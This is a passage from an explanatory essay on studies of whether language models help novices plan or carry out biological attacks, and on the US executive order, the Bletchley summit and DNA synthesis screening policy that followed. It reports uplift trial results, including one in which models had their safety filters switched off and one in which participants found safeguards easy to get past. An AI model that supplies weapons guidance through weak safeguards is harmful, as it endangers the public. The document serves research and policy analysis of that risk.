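The closest successor to RAND's study is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., July 2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The researchers had 527 people write attack plans, 139 of them in biology and the rest in chemical, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Those in the biology group had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some planned with only a search engine and others with an unreleased model, apparently Amazon's own. A third group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. The expert graders did not know which plans had involved the model.

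Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The study had far more participants than RAND's, so it is firmer evidence that a chatbot adds little to a beginner's plan for a biological attack. But the standard is demanding enough that it excluded the operational improvements chemical planners made when they revised their plans with the model.

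A small November 2026 trial changed the baseline to an existing model. Novices planned on paper with either a new model, Beam, or the existing one, Kimi K3, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the result was not statistically significant. This comparison can help a developer decide whether its own release would add to the risk, but it cannot show how much either model adds beyond what the internet provides. If every developer compares its model with the previous one, small gains could add up to a large advantage over a search engine without any single test detecting it.

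Novices did much better with LLMs when solving biology problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices also beat experts without LLMs on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

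The study has some weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, and a few found answers to two of the public tests online. But these flaws could not easily explain such a wide gap. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the participants were not getting as much help as the models could provide. Safeguards were not the main reason, since about 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

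### Novices in a real laboratory

METR (2026), an AI research organisation, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A METR researcher worked with Active Site, a Massachusetts company, to find out whether a beginner could use such knowledge in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, but no instructions beyond safety training. The researchers gave 77 of them LLMs with the safety filters switched off, and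 the other 76 only the internet.

Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The LLM group did better on smaller measures. 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with LLMs came to think less of them, while the internet group grew more confident that an LLM would have helped.

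Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the trial gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means a threefold improvement, but the data don't rule out a doubling.

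The difference in tasks can explain why the laboratory trial and the computer-based study had different results. Both used models of the same generation, some of them identical, so better models cannot be the reason. A computer task is finished once the answer is correct, while a laboratory task still requires days of work in which many other things can go wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, compares the two studies and draws much the same conclusion, that uplift may be far greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

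Some participants failed because they used the wrong materials, not only because of poor technique. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. In the original analysis of one task, 56 people in the LLM group asked for the right materials and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which seemed to point to poor technique. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41%.

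The models had often given bad advice on choices that needed no manual skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable.

### Is tacit knowledge a safeguard?

In December 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which is in tension with its 2024 result. The paper argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey argue that much of what makes such a project succeed can be put into words, so a model can supply it. In dialogues with three models from 2024, they obtained what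 they judged to be accurate guidance for recreating a known virus, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

This does not directly contradict the 2024 study, because the models were newer and Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model could give correct guidance, while RAND's earlier team had asked whether people with a model did better than people without one. Dialogues run by specialists, including the Gopal group's own test of Llama 2, can answer only the first question. The bomb-maker's case is a reason not to assume that amateurs always fail, but chemistry takes different skills from growing living things.

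In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their own laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that biosecurity specialists may be relying too much on inexperience to keep people safe. The Active Site trial offers some support for this view. Its designers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it. Completing the steps in sequence was much harder. About 6% of all participants completed the central sequence in eight weeks, in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. The trial did not test how many would have managed it with more time or could have set up the laboratory themselves.

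## Biological risk in the US executive order and at the Bletchley Park summit

Governments acted before results from any of these controlled studies were available. On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy group, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised red-teaming for national security dangers "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Independent experts would do part of the testing, but Courthouse News pointed out that nobody had explained who they were or how they would be chosen. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already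 on the market and set no penalty for breaking them.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of this promise a legal duty. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot make new law, and a later president can cancel it. To impose the duty on private companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, an existing law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

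*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the text of the executive order, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in many settings and performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The first of its three examples is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other two are powerful cyberattacks and escape from human control. The biological part of the definition therefore depended on how much a model helps non-experts, which nobody had yet measured properly.

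A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to do these things, which covers the kind of retraining that Gopal's group studied. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a test of chatbots with their safeguards on, such as RAND's, could not have shown that a model fell outside the definition.

The executive order required companies developing the models it covered to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected them, and how the model had performed in red-teaming. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, the first of which was helping non-state actors develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This interim rule did not require companies to run the biological tests. The order also did not let the government block a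 release, although Amodei had asked for compulsory tests that a model must pass before release.

Until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³, a threshold a thousand times lower. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters, those capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, to report them. At full theoretical speed, a cluster with that capacity would reach the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because they use only part of a cluster's capacity.

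The lower figure was meant for biological design tools, which generally need much less computing than chatbots. It is unclear how this figure fits the definition, since a model trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences is hardly trained on "broad data", and many such models have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Computing is also a crude measure of danger, since a small model trained on the wrong data could be more hazardous than a large one. The general threshold was higher than the computing used in any training run up to that autumn, so none of the chatbots in the 2023 studies would have crossed it.

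The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend rules to the president. It gave the Defense Department 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government. The Academies were to examine models trained on biological data, the security of the government's pathogen datasets, and ways AI could reduce biological risk. The order required only a public consultation and a report on open-weight models, which Bengio had asked governments to restrict.

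**DNA screening.** The most concrete biological measure covered purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA rather than AI. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework telling companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA which sequences to look for, how to check customers, and how to report suspicious orders. Within another 180 days, every federal agency that funds life-science research had to require the researchers it funds to buy only from suppliers that follow the framework. Suppliers could show that they followed it by attesting to it themselves.

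The condition applied to buyers with federal funding. A DNA company could still choose not to screen, but it would lose those customers, who make up a large part of the American research market. The government could therefore change the industry's behaviour without a new law, but a company could still sell unscreened DNA to a private laboratory or an individual. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the measure but observed that it would not affect "lone malicious actors who do not receive federal funding", the people Amodei had warned about. The condition could still make their task harder if suppliers found it simpler to screen all customers, but the order did not require this.

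### Where the clauses came from

The 2023 studies probably made these measures seem more urgent, but most of the measures cannot have originated with the studies. According to CSET, biosecurity advisers had recommended compulsory DNA screening for nearly two decades. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and most suppliers had already committed to screening through an industry consortium. The link between AI and biological weapons was also familiar in Washington before the MIT class met. RAND's president listed the design of advanced biological weapons among AI's dangers in Senate testimony on 8 March (Matheny, 2023).

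For the clauses on AI models, RAND's advice is a more likely source than any experiment. On 19 September a senior information scientist there, Jeff Alstott, gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals. As Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, set them out, several closely resemble the order that followed six weeks later:

| Alstott's proposal | Executive Order 14110 |
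|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters; planned rules on customer checks cover foreign users of American cloud services |
| Developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Same threshold, but developers only report how they protect the models |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their own test results |
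| DNA suppliers check all customers and screen orders above a set length | A screening framework that binds only federally funded buyers |

Alstott's remaining proposal, a protected channel through which companies could share safety problems, has no clear counterpart in the order's section on AI safety.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, summarised the story in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to the letter, Politico found that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked mainly on Section 4, which contains the clauses described here. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes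 a RAND spokesperson who described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions, and said that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers.

Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's proposals. It covered most of the same subjects, but with weaker measures. Alstott had wanted independent assessments that could hold back an unsafe model, and the order did not provide for any.

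Much of the criticism concerned money. Open Philanthropy, which *Propaganda or Science* had criticised, gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records that Matheny could spend the gift at his discretion and divided it among technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund. Open Philanthropy had given $5.5 million on similar terms in April. DailyAI described these grants as earmarked for AI and biosecurity, which is wrong for at least part of the October gift.

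The ties went beyond the grants. Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic until December 2023. Before joining RAND, he founded CSET and worked in the Biden White House, where he recruited a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money at the time, and that Open Philanthropy's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

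These connections are a good reason to examine the evidence behind the order, which was thin on biology. Alstott told the Senate that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics, but his written testimony cited no experiment. RAND's interim report, published two weeks before the order, was more careful. RAND published its finding of no significant difference three months after the order, so Biden's staff could not have weighed it. The finding might not have changed much, since a reporting duty is a reasonable way to learn about an unmeasured danger, and DNA screening is useful even against an attacker who has never used a chatbot. It would have been a stronger objection to a licensing system or a ban on open models, but the order imposed neither.

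### Bletchley Park

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Biological misuse had been on the agenda from the start. The scope document, published in September, limited the meeting to the most capable general models and to specialised models with dangerous abilities. It divided their risks into misuse and loss of control, and its first examples of misuse were biological attacks and cyberattacks.

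The government's risk papers, published in the last week of October, were more restrained than the American testimony. One, an assessment of generative AI up to 2025, said the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. It warned that AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about biological and other weapons. According to the assessment, the need for components, equipment and tacit knowledge was likely to remain an obstacle, but that obstacle had been shrinking and AI might shrink it further.

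In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned more starkly that AI could "make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons" if governments got this wrong. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test new models so that companies were not the only judges of their own products.

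The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They wrote that they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", referring to deliberate misuse and loss of control. The declaration does not mention biological weapons or explain how a chatbot could lead to an attack. That vagueness probably made the declaration easier for so many governments to accept.

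According to the chair's summary of that day's discussion of misuse, participants thought that models such as GPT-4 might make it slightly easier for less sophisticated people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. That was a fair assessment given what was known in November 2023. Participants also thought the danger would grow as models became more capable, and they considered companies' safeguards necessary but insufficient.

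The signatories promised to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, develop national policies, support an international research network and meet again. They did not commit to testing models or to DNA screening, and they set no threshold for unacceptable danger. Each country could choose its own approach. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies agreed that states should help test new models before and after release, but this agreement was also voluntary. A scientific report commissioned at the summit and led by Bengio became the *International AI Safety Report*.

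Critics objected that this agenda neglected people whom AI was already harming. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including British trade unions and human rights groups, published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a missed opportunity and complaining that it had shut out the workers and communities most affected. American critics had a similar worry about the policy fellows Open Philanthropy was funding in Washington. Fortune (2023), quoting Politico, reported fears that a focus on long-term risks would "divert Congress from more immediate rules" for technology firms.

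The organisers had answered in the scope document that bias, misinformation and job losses were serious, but that other international bodies and national governments were already working on them. In London on 1 November, Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, took a position between the organisers and their critics. She named AI-made biological weapons as a threat to humanity's existence, but argued that for an elderly patient, losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm is existential too.

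Biden's order is some evidence against the critics, because it covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as biological weapons. Later events in Britain support the critics, because in February 2025 the government renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and would not work on bias.

### What became of the measures

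The rules on AI models ended in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it. The law firm Linklaters read the revocation as a sign of a lighter approach to regulation. Before the revocation, the Department of Homeland Security had delivered its report, and the consultation on open-weight models had ended in July 2024 with advice to monitor them but not to restrict them for the time being. The National Academies published the study that the order had requested in March 2025, after the order was revoked.

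The federal government returned to model testing on 2 June 2026, this time with a focus on hacking. Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Officials test models' hacking abilities to decide which ones qualify. The order does not mention biology, and it states that nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Fortune, 2026). His description is only partly right, because Biden's reporting duty was compulsory and covered biological weapons.

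Developers can still have their models tested for other dangers. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already voluntarily submitted models to a Commerce Department centre for security testing.

The British institute has been the summit's most lasting result. In May 2024 it reported that several models had answered more than 600 of its private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. Like Gryphon's, these questions tested only knowledge, but this time a public body wrote them and published a result. The institute has relied on agreements with developers for access to their models.

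The Trump administration kept DNA screening but was late in updating the rules. The White House had published the framework in April 2024, with the funding condition due to begin a year later. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it will take full effect in October 2027.

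The new policy keeps Biden's funding condition but makes it much stricter. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, explains the main changes. NIST will verify the screening software and test it with mock attacks, so a supplier's assurance is no longer enough. Suppliers must check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA in a laboratory. They must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

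Esvelt, who conceived the MIT exercise, thought the policy would make misuse harder. But he wanted suppliers to screen every customer, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one of many tools. She argued for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

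The policy still leaves out buyers without federal funding, the gap that CSET identified in 2023. Its reach abroad depends on commercial pressure. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards without a treaty to keep their access to the American market. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In the United States, members of both parties have introduced screening bills in the House and the Senate. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier, regardless of the customer, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. Companies that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to support such a law, since they compete with firms that do not.
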